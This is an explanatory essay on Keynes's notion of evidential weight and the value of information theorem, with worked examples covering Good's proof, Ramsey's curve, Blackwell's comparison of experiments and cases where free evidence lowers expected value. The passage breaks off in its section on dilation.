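# Evidential weight and the decision to keep gathering evidence

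## What evidential weight is and why it bears on when to act

Evidential weight is the amount of relevant evidence on which a probability rests, whichever way that evidence points. John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) named the idea, and philosophers and economists have argued since about whether and how it should affect decisions. A probability of 1/2 can rest on years of careful measurement or on almost no evidence. A government deciding about carbon emissions or a new AI technology may have only a probability based on little evidence, and must then decide whether to act on it or find out more first.

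Someone tosses a coin a thousand times and counts about five hundred heads. A second coin has never been tossed and may be bent. A sensible person would say that the first coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads next time. The same person would also say 1/2 for the second coin, having no reason to favour either side. The two probabilities are equal, even though only the first is based on a record of tosses.

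### Probability, learning and expected utility

Probability here means degree of belief: how confident a person is that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Degrees of belief have to fit together. If two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities, so anyone who gives heads 1/2 must give tails 1/2 as well (ignoring the coin's edge). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents this as the standard view of belief, together with a rule for learning called conditionalization. A person who learns that E is true, and learns nothing else, should adopt as the new probability of X the old probability of X given E:

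p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E)

Before anyone looks at a rolled fair die, the probability of a six is 1/6. A friend then peeks and truthfully reports that the number is even. The probability of "six and even" was 1/6 and the probability of "even" was 1/2, so the new probability of a six is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3.

To get from beliefs to choices we need a decision problem. It consists of the acts open to a person, the states the world might be in, and a payoff for each act in each state. Suppose a stranger offers a bet on the next toss of a coin, with these payoffs:

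| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | +10 | −8 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are in units of utility, which measure how much each outcome is worth to the person, so they need no further correction for a dislike of risk. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. If heads has probability 1/2, taking the bet has an expected utility of (1/2 × 10) − (1/2 × 8) = 1. Declining has an expected utility of 0. Under orthodox decision theory, people should choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the person should take the bet. More generally, if p is the probability of heads, the bet has an expected utility of 10p − 8(1 − p), which is above zero whenever p is greater than 4/9.

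This calculation has no place for the thousand tosses. It comes out at 1 for either coin.

### Weight and balance

Keynes set out the missing idea in chapter 6 of his book. By an "argument" he meant a conclusion together with the evidence for it, and he held that the argument's probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. New relevant evidence may raise or lower that probability, but he thought it always gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion", which he called an increase in weight.

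Keynes took probability to be a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, rather than anyone's actual degree of belief. The distinction between weight and probability doesn't depend on this theory. Keynes himself restated the distinction in terms of frequencies, where weight increases when one can replace a broad reference class with a narrower one inside it.

Keynes counts evidence as relevant if some part of it bears on the conclusion, even if the parts cancel out. Suppose the untested coin is tossed twice and lands heads once and tails once. The probability of heads is still 1/2, but the two tosses are relevant by this definition and have added weight. A thousand tosses can add a great deal of weight and still leave the probability at 1/2.

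Keynes offered no unit for measuring weight and doubted that there was one, but he did give some rules for comparing weights. Adding relevant evidence raises the weight of an argument. A claim and its denial always have equal weight, because whatever brings the claim closer to proof also brings its denial closer to disproof. But a comparison is guaranteed only when two arguments share a conclusion and one body of evidence includes all of the other plus something more. Keynes's rules don't settle, for example, whether a record of fifty tosses weighs more than an engineer's report on the shape of the coin.

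Scholars also disagree about what Keynes meant by weight. At one point he describes it as a comparison between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance, and later in the chapter as the amount of relevant evidence. These definitions can give different results. A geologist who drills a first hole and finds an unsuspected fault has gained evidence, but has also learned that there is much more to know than anyone had supposed. If weight is knowledge relative to ignorance, it may have fallen. Brekel (2022) defends a relative interpretation that comes from the economist Jochen Runde. The amount of evidence is the more common reading and the one that fits Keynes's claim that new evidence always adds weight.

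Weight contrasts with the balance of evidence, which is how strongly the evidence as a whole favours one hypothesis over another. Keynes suggested, as a metaphor, that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that evidence can balance evenly for different reasons. There may be too little of it, as with the untested coin, or there may be plenty that conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses report opposite biases in a coin. The balance is even in both cases, but the weight is greater with the witnesses.

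The phrase "weight of evidence" often means balance. Peden (2018) warns that some writers use it for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and that lawyers use it for the balance of evidence on guilt or innocence. Many statisticians, following I. J. Good and Alan Turing, use it for a logarithmic measure of how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over a rival. This measure can differ sharply from weight in Keynes's sense. Five hundred heads in a thousand tosses carry a lot of weight in Keynes's sense, but the statisticians' measure is zero if the rival hypotheses are that the coin has a 60% chance of heads and that it has a 40% chance.

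For Keynes, a probability is the degree to which particular evidence supports a conclusion, and 1/2 is the correct degree for each coin. No later toss can show that 1/2 was wrong on the evidence available earlier. Keynes therefore rejected the view, which he linked to the logician Augustus De Morgan, that the evidence about the first coin has more weight only in the sense that its 1/2 is more likely to be the right probability.

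Weight also differs from precision. Statisticians of Keynes's time described the precision of an estimate by its "probable error", the distance from the estimate within which the true value is as likely as not to lie. More evidence usually shrinks the probable error. But suppose the data show that a quantity is 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and further evidence then rules out 6 and 7. The investigator now knows more, yet the remaining possibilities may be more spread out. Keynes used a case like this to argue that weight and probable error are connected in many scientific problems, but not necessarily in all. He returned to weight in *The General Theory* (1936). As *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts, he noted there that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable", and he referred readers to his earlier chapter on weight.

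### The puzzle of the single bet

Weight is distinct from probability, and expected utility does not take weight into account. A single bet on one toss is therefore worth the same with either coin. This seems wrong to many people. I suspect most of us would want to toss the second coin a few times before betting on it.

Weight could change which act is best now, making a bet on the tested coin better than a bet on the untested one. Or it could leave that ranking unchanged and affect whether to choose now or gather more evidence first.

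Most of the experimental evidence concerns the choice between bets. The best-known case comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each preference is for the bet with known odds. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No set of probabilities satisfies both, so the two preferences together contradict expected utility.

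How much this shows is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pattern robust among many experimental subjects but also cites experiments in which it was rarer than people usually suppose. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose work the entry discusses, think subjects may be carrying over a habit from ordinary life, where a person who offers you a bet on an urn probably knows something about the urn. And because the pattern concerns which bet people take, it doesn't show how much they would give up to look inside the urn first.

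Some philosophers conclude that the theory of belief needs changing. On their view, called imprecise probability, a person's belief state is a set of probability functions. For the tested coin, every function in the set gives heads a probability of 1/2. For the untested coin, the set covers every value from 0 to 1, so a decision rule that penalises wide ranges can favour the tested coin. This represents a difference between the coins, but the width of the range is a poor measure of weight, because the two conflicting witnesses add evidence and may not narrow the range.

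Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference between the coins already shows up in how far each probability would move if new evidence came in. One more head barely changes the probability for the tested coin but may change it a lot for the untested one. Philosophers call this resistance to change resilience. The reply is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer the tested coin for a single bet, since resilience does not affect that bet's expected utility.

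### Choosing an act and choosing when to act

Resilience matters once the person can do something besides take or decline the bet. We can add a third act to the table, which is to toss the coin a few times and then decide. This act has no fixed payoff under heads or tails, because the person's decision depends on the results of the tosses. But it has an expected utility like any other act, and that expected utility differs between the two coins.

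The bet is worth taking as long as the probability of heads is above 4/9. With the tested coin, it would take more than a hundred tails in a row to bring the probability below 4/9, so a few extra tosses are a waste of time. With the untested coin, a single tail could be enough. If the early tosses suggest a bias towards tails, the person can decline a bad bet, and if they suggest a bias towards heads, the person can take a bet that is better than it first looked. Someone who can test the coin for free should therefore prefer the stranger to offer the bet on the untested coin, which reverses the usual preference. This follows from ordinary expected utility, with no special allowance for weight.

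Which act is best on the present evidence is a separate question from whether to act on that evidence or gather more first. Under expected utility theory, the answer to the first question is the same for both coins, and anyone who wants a different answer has to revise the theory. The answer to the second can differ between the coins without any revision, which is a good reason to pursue the question of timing and set aside the dispute about single bets. Keynes also raised the question of timing, but he could find no principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence, a difficulty that *On Keynes's conception of the Weight of Evidence* calls the stopping problem.

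Low weight alone does not settle whether to wait. If the stranger forbids any testing, the untested coin is a bet at 1/2 and there is nothing to wait for. So the person first has to ask what further evidence is available, how probable each result is, and whether any result would change the choice. If the bet paid 10 on heads and cost nothing on tails, no number of tosses could make declining the better act, and low weight would be no reason to delay.

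Tests also take money and time. The stranger may lose patience and withdraw the offer, and a person who is still tossing then misses a bet worth taking.

It also matters whether the person can undo the choice. Someone who moves to a new town and rents a house can leave when the lease runs out, and will have learned a good deal about the town by then. But if they sold the family farm to make the move, they may never be able to buy it back.

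## Why free evidence never lowers expected value

Free tosses raise the expected utility of a bet on the untested coin. Evidence is free if it arrives before the choice and the decision-maker gives up no money, time or opportunity to get it. More generally, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Philosophers call this result the value of information theorem and usually credit it to a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, although several people had reached it before him.

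### A worked example

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives a case with small numbers. Someone knows that the weather outside is sunny, windy or rainy, and thinks the three equally likely. They can stay in or go out, with these payoffs in utility:

| | Sunny | Windy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 14 | 6 | 1 |

Staying in has an expected utility of 8, while going out has an expected utility of (14 + 6 + 1)/3 = 7. Without further evidence, the person should stay in.

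Now suppose a housemate has just come home, and the housemate's coat will be wet if it is raining and dry if it isn't. With probability 1/3 the coat is wet, and the person stays in and gets 8. With probability 2/3 the coat is dry. Sunny and windy then have a probability of 1/2 each, so going out is worth (14 + 6)/2 = 10, and the person goes out. The expected utility of checking the coat and then choosing is

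(1/3 × 8) + (2/3 × 10) = 28/3

or about 9.33. Choosing at once is worth 8. The difference of 4/3 is the value of information: the expected utility of choosing after learning minus the expected utility of choosing now, before any cost of learning.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose a person will face a choice and can learn something first. The expected utility of learning and then choosing, calculated from the person's present probabilities, is at least as high as that of choosing now. It is strictly higher if there is some chance of a finding that would make the act they would choose now worse than another. The proof needs these assumptions:

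- The evidence is free, and the same acts remain open afterwards with the same payoffs.
- The evidence is true.
- The possible findings form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true in each state of the world, and the person learns that one. "Raining" and "not raining" form a partition. "Sunny or windy" and "windy or rainy" do not, because both are true on a windy day.
- The person will conditionalize on whatever they learn.
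- The person will then choose an act with the highest expected utility.
- The state of the world does not depend on which act the person chooses. Staying in doesn't make it rain.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that the person must also be certain in advance that they will update and choose in this way. Looking must also not change the relevant facts. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up before he needs it.

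It can also be hard to say whether evidence is free. Savage (1972), in a later edition of his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, considers a sick person who could learn whether their illness is fatal. The person expects to live fairly cheerfully in doubt but in agony with a definite answer, and so declines to ask. Savage suggests that the refusal may be rational because the distress means the information isn't free, though he admits that this reading may seem forced. All of these assumptions can fail, some in ordinary situations.

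### The proof

Good's proof compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. For each act A and each possible finding E, let

g(A, E) = the sum, over all states H, of P(H and E) × the utility of A in H

This is the part of the act's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the finding is E. In the weather example the values are:

| | Raining | Not raining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 8/3 | 16/3 | 8 |
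| Go out | 1/3 | 20/3 | 7 |

Because the findings form a partition, each row adds up to the expected utility of its act. A person who chooses now must take a whole row, so the best they can do is the row with the largest total, which is 8.

A person who learns first will know which column they are in before they choose. After the finding E, each act has an expected utility of g(A, E)/P(E). Dividing by P(E) changes every entry in the column by the same factor, so the best act is the one with the largest entry. To value this in advance, the person multiplies the result for each column by the chance of landing in that column, which is P(E) again. The two factors cancel, leaving the sum of the largest entries: 8/3 + 20/3 = 28/3. In general:

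Choose now: the maximum over A of [the sum over E of g(A, E)]

Learn first: the sum over E of [the maximum over A of g(A, E)]

A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. In every column, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry in the row with the largest total, so the sum of the largest entries is at least that row's total. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the same argument in Good's notation.

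The proof also shows that learning adds nothing if the row the person would choose now has the largest entry in every column. If another row has a larger entry in some column, the person gains the difference. Here "go out" exceeds "stay in" by 20/3 − 16/3 = 4/3 in the "not raining" column, which is the entire value of checking the coat.

Free evidence adds no expected value if the most it can do is make another act tie with the original choice. If a sunny day outside were worth 10 instead of 14, going out after seeing a dry coat would have an expected value of 8, the same as staying in. The person might go out, but they would expect to gain nothing by it. By Torsell's summary of the condition, this would be a strict gain, because the set of best acts differs between the two findings. Pettigrew's condition correctly rules it out, because it requires that the original choice no longer be among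 the best.

### Why looking helps

Savage argues the main point more briefly by noting that the person "is free to ignore the observation". Someone who checks the coat can stay in whether or not it is dry, and this plan is still worth 8. Checking also makes other plans possible, such as going out only if the coat is dry, and adding plans can't lower the value of the best one.

He works through an example about buying grapes of uncertain quality. The shopper can buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds, and on present information one pound is best, with an expected utility of 1. The shopper can first make an observation with five possible results, perhaps by tasting a few grapes. A plan assigns one of the four amounts to each of the five results, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans. Under the best plan, the shopper buys more as the results improve, from nothing after the worst result to three pounds after the best.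 This plan has an expected utility of about 1.26, so the observation is worth about 0.26. Learning the quality for certain would raise expected utility to 2, so the observation is worth about a quarter as much as perfect information.

By the same reasoning, evidence loses its value if the person can already get the payoffs of an informed plan without it, as Pettigrew shows with a different example. Suppose going to a nearby covered market has a payoff of 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 8 if it is rainy, the same payoffs as checking the coat and going out only if it is dry. The person can go straight to the market and expect 28/3, so checking the coat adds nothing. The value of evidence therefore depends on the available acts as well as on the evidence itself.

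### How true evidence can make things worse

The theorem needs a proof because a true piece of evidence can leave a person worse off. Suppose that in the original example it is windy. The coat is dry, so the person goes out and gets 6. Without looking at the coat, they would have stayed in and got 8. They end up 2 units worse off, even though they learned something true, updated correctly and chose the best act on their evidence.

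If it is sunny, looking at the coat gains the person 6 units. If it is rainy, they stay in either way and gain nothing. The average change is (6 − 2 + 0)/3 = 4/3, which is the value of information again. The theorem is therefore about what a person should expect before looking. Looking can still turn out badly, and a bad result doesn't show that it was a mistake to look.

Pettigrew links this to Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer an option however a question is answered, you should prefer it before you know the answer. Whether the person sees a wet coat or a dry one, they will think their choice at least as good as the one they would have made without looking, though after seeing a dry coat they may change their mind once they feel the wind. So they should prefer to look.

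### Ramsey's curve

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, reached the result in the 1920s by a different method. His manuscript, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), stayed unpublished for about sixty years. In it, he considers how the best attainable expected utility changes with probability.

The bet from the previous section, which pays 10 on heads and loses 8 on tails, illustrates his idea. On a graph of expected utility against the probability of heads, p, declining the bet is a flat line at 0. Taking it is a straight line that rises from −8 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1, crossing zero at p = 4/9. The person picks whichever act has the higher line, so their best attainable expected utility is 0 up to p = 4/9 and then climbs to 10.

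This bent line is convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between any two of its points never passes below it. Every decision problem with two states gives a convex curve, because each act's expected value is a straight line and the curve follows the highest of these lines at each point. At any p, the curve meets the line of the act that is best there. On either side of p, the curve is at least as high as that act's line, so a straight line joining a point of the curve on one side to a point on the other can't pass below the curve at p.

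If some evidence will move p either up or down, the two possible later values, weighted by their probabilities, average to the present p. If we join the points on the curve at these two values with a straight line, the line's height at the present p is the expected utility of learning first, and the curve's height there is the expected utility of choosing now. Ramsey labelled the vertical gap between them PQ. Because the curve is convex, the gap is never negative.

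Suppose the untested coin is equally likely to have a 3/4 chance of heads or a 1/4 chance of heads. Now p is 1/2 and the bet is worth 1. If a trial toss lands heads, p rises to 5/8 and the bet is worth 3.25. If it lands tails, p falls to 3/8, and the person declines and gets 0. The two results are equally likely, so tossing first is worth 1.625, a gain of 0.625. For the coin already tossed a thousand times, one more toss moves p by about a twentieth of a percentage point. Both possible values of p lie on the same straight stretch of the curve, so the gain is zero.

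Ramsey assumed that a person can adjust the act continuously, as a farmer can plant slightly more or less of a crop, and that different settings are best at different probabilities. His curve therefore has no straight stretches. Its second derivative is positive everywhere, so any evidence that changes the probability has a positive value. With only two acts to choose from, evidence can change the probability and still have no value for the decision. Ramsey had Keynes in mind and associated the gain from evidence with an increase in "weight".

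Skyrms shows that the argument from the curve also works for less definite kinds of learning, such as a glimpse in poor light that makes something likely but not certain. The argument holds as long as the person trusts the change of opinion in advance. This means that their current probability for a claim, on the supposition that they will later give it a probability of 0.7, must also be 0.7.

### The question the theorem was meant to answer

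In 1914 the philosopher C. D. Broad worried about why a probability based on more information should be preferable to one based on less, if both are calculated correctly. Keynes took up the puzzle in 1921. It is hard to solve on his logical theory because, under that theory, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence.

In 1957 A. J. Ayer turned this into a challenge, using the example of a racehorse called Eclipse. As Torsell recounts it, one probability that Eclipse will win rests only on the fact that the champion jockey is riding, and another rests on that fact and many more. Anyone would rather bet using the better-informed probability, but Ayer thought the logical theory could not explain why. Good gave a practical answer in 1967. Choosing after taking in the extra evidence has at least as high an expected utility as choosing without it.

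Ayer, though, asked about evidence a person already has, whereas Good's proof concerns evidence a person could gather. Good replied that looking up what one already knows is like consulting a record, which is a free observation. Graves (1989) objects that Good treats the two cases as one, and gives a version of the argument that makes the timing explicit. The theorem applies directly to the decision whether to act now or find out more, because that decision concerns evidence still to come.

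Good had several predecessors besides Ramsey. Nils-Eric Sahlin, in his preamble to Ramsey's note, cites an 1876 note by C. S. Peirce on the economy of research as an early discussion of the problem. Savage proved a version of the theorem in 1954, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer analysed the value of sampling in 1961. The earliest published argument that Torsell found is by Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who spent the academic year 1929/30 in Cambridge. It appeared in 1931, and philosophers largely overlooked it.

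Hosiasson compared two people who make the same long series of bets, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates her argument with a bag of coins. Red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins land heads 30% of the time, and the average for the bag is 50%, so 40 of every 100 coins are red. Both people can bet on any coin, winning 10 for heads and losing 8 for tails. Suppose there are 100 coins and heads come up exactly as often as expected. Someone who can't see the colours takes all 100 bets, wins 50, loses 50, and ends up with 100. Someone who sees the colours bets only on the red coins, wins 32 times, loses 8 times, and ends up with 256.

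This argument concerns actual winnings, because it assumes that frequencies match probabilities. Hosiasson wasn't satisfied with that assumption, so she added another argument about expected gains. The second argument doesn't assume that the outcomes of the bets match their probabilities, but it still assumes that each kind of case turns up as often as expected. Good's proof needs no assumption about frequencies.

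### Comparing one source of evidence with another

People often have to choose between two sources of evidence, rather than between some evidence and none. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) treated an experiment as a set of probability distributions over its results, one for each state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever acts are available, a person can use it to achieve any pattern of expected losses that the other allows. Everyone then expects to do at least as well with the more informative experiment, whatever their payoffs and prior probabilities.

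QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains a simpler test, in which one experiment is at least as informative as another exactly when adding random noise to the first one's results reproduces the second's. Suppose a forecast of rain or no rain is right 90% of the time in either kind of weather. A friend passes the forecast on but randomly reverses it one time in four. The friend's version is right only 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), and nobody has a reason to prefer it. Having no evidence is the extreme case, in which the noise removes all the information, so the value of information theorem follows from Blackwell's comparison.

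In 1951 Blackwell proved that passing the noise test makes an experiment more informative, and he proved the converse for problems with two states. Other statisticians then established the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without this restriction.

Many pairs of experiments fail the test in both directions. In the weather example, learning whether it is sunny raises expected utility to (1/3 × 14) + (2/3 × 8) = 10, which is more than the 28/3 from learning whether it is rainy. But a person deciding whether to bring in the washing may care only about rain and prefer to learn about that, so neither piece of information is better for every decision. Keynes's rules for comparing weight also leave some pairs unranked. A person choosing between two studies may therefore need to know what decision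 the studies are for, because "more evidence" doesn't always determine which to choose.

### Evidence and the accuracy of belief

People also gather evidence when no decision depends on it. Oddie (1997), in *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, asked why anyone should run an experiment in that case, and proved a counterpart of the theorem for the value of beliefs themselves.

Pettigrew explains the result with the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the person's probability for each claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 1. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that anyone with coherent probabilities expects them to be more accurate than any other particular set. With any strictly proper measure, free and true evidence that comes from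 a partition never lowers expected accuracy, and it raises expected accuracy whenever some possible finding would change the person's probabilities.

People can, without contradiction, expect their present probabilities to be more accurate than any others they could adopt now and also expect learning to improve them. They don't know which new probabilities they will end up with. Learning gives them different probabilities in different states of the world, and these can be more accurate than any single set used in every state.

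As with decisions, the guarantee covers only the average. Pettigrew imagines someone who gives sun a probability of 10%, wind 40% and rain 50%. It is sunny, and they learn that it isn't raining. They move to 20% for sun and 80% for wind, and their Brier score, on which higher is more accurate, falls from about 0.593 to 0.573 because they have become much more confident of wind. Before they learned whether it was raining, however, their expected score was about 0.81 without that evidence and about 0.95 with it.

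The goal of accuracy can provide a reason to gather more evidence when the practical theorem provides none. One more toss of the thoroughly tested coin will not change whether the bet is worth taking, but it will slightly improve the expected accuracy of the person's beliefs about the coin. A person who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to keep tossing if the tosses are free.

### When evidence has a price

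Savage subtracted an observation's expected cost from its value. Checking the coat is worth 4/3, so the person should check if it costs 1 unit of utility but not if it costs 2. The theorem can't settle whether to check, because it establishes only that the value is never below zero. It also never requires anyone to stop. If the next toss is free, tossing again is at least as good as deciding now, and the same will be true of the toss after that. If each toss has a cost, a person deciding when to bet has to estimate how much further tosses are worth and compare that with what they cost.

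## Where the free-evidence theorem fails

If one of the theorem's assumptions fails, a person can have reason to refuse free evidence or even to pay to avoid it. Depending on the case, this may mean that the evidence isn't worth having or that the person is using a bad rule for updating or choosing.

### Findings that overlap

The theorem assumes that the possible findings form a partition, so no two of them can be true together. Pettigrew describes a case in which they overlap, simplified from an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Picture an unmarked dial with one hand, which points to one of four positions. Number them 1 to 4 around the dial, and suppose the person thinks them equally likely. A glance rules out only the position opposite the true one. If the hand is at 1, the person learns that it is at 4, 1 or 2. They can make either of two bets or reject both:

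| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on odd | 4 | −6 | 4 | −6 |
| Bet on even | −6 | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| Reject both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without looking, each bet has an expected utility of −1, so the person rejects both and gets 0. Now suppose they look while the hand is at 1. They conditionalize and give positions 4, 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each. The probability that the position is even is now 2/3, so the bet on even has an expected utility of (2/3 × 4) − (1/3 × 6) = 2/3. They take it and lose 6. They would lose 6 wherever the hand was, because an odd position has two even neighbours and vice versa. The person can work this out beforehand, so they should expect to lose 6 if they look.

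The same glance would be valuable for a different decision. If the bets were on "1 or 2" and "3 or 4" at the same stakes, the person would pick the winning bet every time and gain 4.

Some theorists, including Skyrms and Nielsen, measure the value of looking by averaging what the person will expect from their choice after looking. On that measure, looking is worth 2/3 even with the odd and even bets, because the person always expects to gain 2/3 after looking. Pettigrew rejects the measure here because the person knows in advance that they will lose 6. The two measures agree whenever the evidence is true and comes from a partition.

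Only a hand at 1 produces the evidence "4, 1 or 2", so anyone who knew they had this evidence could infer that the hand was at 1 and avoid the loss. The case therefore works only if people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow defend this possibility using a dial with sixty positions. If people always knew their evidence, they could read the exact position off a blurry glance, which is implausible. Ahmed and Salow also consider the objection that a glance would make the true position more probable than its neighbours. They reply that looking still leads to a sure loss at some stakes, as long as each neighbour gets a probability above 1/4. They don't claim to have shown that human perception works this way, only that the theorem depends on the assumption that it doesn't.

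Another of Pettigrew's examples has an easier solution. A friend's handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, with equal probability. If asked, the friend will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those colours and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Someone who doesn't know the colour is offered a gamble that wins 3 on teal and loses 2 otherwise. Its expected utility is −1/3, so they decline it if they don't ask. If they ask and conditionalize on the friend's words, teal has a probability of 1/2 whatever the friend says, and they always take the gamble. Asking therefore seems to lower their expected utility from 0 to −1/3.

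But someone who knows the friend's habits should conditionalize on the fact that the friend said those words. They can then infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre, and they decline the gamble. They gamble only after hearing "rose or teal", and asking is worth 1/3. So the evidence was worth having in this case, and the mistake was in how the person updated on it.

Miriam Schoenfield proved in 2017 that conditionalizing on the fact that one received the evidence has the highest expected utility in general. Facts of this kind always form a partition. Philosophers dispute whether a person looking at the dial can update this way, because the person would have to know which evidence they had received. If they can't, they have a good reason not to look before betting on odd or even.

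### Weaker conditions and different advice

The theorem survives some kinds of overlap. Pettigrew reports a result by John Geanakoplos (1989) that the theorem holds if three conditions are met. The evidence must be true. Whatever a person learns, they must also learn that their evidence establishes at least that much. And if two possible findings overlap, one must lie wholly inside the other. For example, someone awake might learn that they are awake, while someone dreaming can't rule out either possibility. The finding "awake" lies inside the finding "awake or dreaming", so the theorem still holds. The dial fails the third condition because "4, 1 or 2" and "1, 2 or 3" overlap without either containing the other. Nilanjan Das (2023) gives similar conditions.

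Kevin Dorst and colleagues (2021) instead looked for a condition on how a person's present probabilities relate to their later ones. They proved that the theorem holds exactly when the person satisfies a condition called Total Trust. For any quantity and any threshold, on the supposition that the person will later expect the quantity to be at least the threshold, their present expectation of it must also be at least the threshold. This is stronger than requiring the present probabilities to be an average of the possible later ones, a requirement that is met on the dial even though the theorem fails there. To see that Total Trust fails on the dial, let the quantity be the payoff of the bet on even and the threshold be 2/3. The person will later expect at least 2/3 only if the hand is at an odd position, where the bet pays −6, so on the supposition that they will expect at least 2/3, they now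 expect −6.

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. The answers to a question form a partition, and the person may choose any pattern of dependence, including doing the same thing whatever the answer. They don't need to learn the answer, since they could program a computer to choose a bet according to what a coin is made of and never find out themselves. In the dial example, a person should welcome a device that bets on odd when the hand is at an odd position and on even when it isn't. Looking also makes the bet depend on the hand's position, but in a pattern nobody would choose.

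This advice is safe because it only adds to the available plans. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye thinks it is too weak to replace the theorem. A person who decides at once already makes their act depend on a trivial question, such as whether a double-headed coin will land heads, so the advice gives them no reason to wait for informative evidence. Ye defends a principle for "resolute" people, who will carry out whichever available plan looked best before they gathered the evidence. Under this principle, they should always prefer the more informative of two free experiments, even if the findings overlap. At the dial, they could at least plan to reject both bets whatever they saw, so looking would not harm them.

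### Aversion to risk

In the cases so far, people maximize expected utility. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory (2013), someone can reasonably give extra importance to a gamble's worse outcomes. To value the gamble, they start with the utility of its worst outcome and add each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a factor. In expected utility theory, the factor is p, the probability of getting at least the better outcome. In Buchak's theory, it is r(p), where the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², an increase they have a 1/2 chance of getting counts for only a quarter of its size.

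Ye uses this function in the following choice:

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Gamble A's worst payoff is 0. There is a 1/2 chance of at least 1 and a 1/6 chance of 2, so A is worth (1/2)² + (1/6)² = 10/36. Gamble B's worst payoff is −1, with a 5/6 chance of at least 0 and a 1/3 chance of 4. B is worth −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 5/36, so the person chooses A.

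Suppose a free test would show whether state 3 holds. If it does, both gambles pay 0. If it doesn't, state 1 has probability 1/3 and state 2 has probability 2/3. A is then worth 1 + (1/3)² = 10/9 and B is worth −1 + 5 × (2/3)² = 11/9, so the person switches to B. Taking the test therefore has the same payoffs as choosing B from the start, which the person values half as much as A before the test. They would pay up to 5/36 of a unit to avoid the test. Someone who maximizes expected utility would choose B with or without the test and lose nothing by taking it.

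The trouble comes from giving up the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a preference between two gambles can't depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. A and B both pay 0 in state 3, yet ruling out state 3 reverses the person's preference. Some theorists give up the axiom because of choices described by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Both preferences can seem reasonable, but together they violate the axiom.

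Critics of risk-weighted theory consider it a serious flaw that the theory can make it rational to refuse free evidence. A bookmaker who knew the person's preferences could charge them for not running the test. Ahmed and Salow consider several replies, including that such bookmakers don't exist. They also point out that under a theory that permits more caution than expected utility theory, the danger that true evidence will mislead may matter more. A critic who assumes that everyone must welcome free evidence therefore assumes part of what is in dispute.

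A resolute person could take the test and stick to A, and the test would then do no harm. But they would have to choose A while preferring B, which many decision theorists consider irrational. Still, the evidence is true and comes from a partition, and the person objects to it only because they expect to change their mind. That counts more against the combination of risk-weighting and later reconsideration than against the test.

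### Evidence that widens a range of probabilities

If a person's belief state is a set of probability functions, learning the answer to a question can make their probability for a claim less precise, whatever the answer is. Philosophers call this dilation. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* presents a case due to Teddy Seidenfeld that combines a fair coin with a World Cup result. A second coin of unknown bias can replace the World Cup result.

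Suppose the second coin's chance of heads, q, is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and someone tosses both coins. The probability that the coins match is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for every q, so the person gives a match a precise probability of 1/2. If they then see that the fair coin has landed heads, the coins match only if the second coin is also heads, so the probability of a match ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If they see tails, a match requires tails on the second coin, and the range is the same. Either result adds to the person's evidence but widens their range of probabilities for a match.

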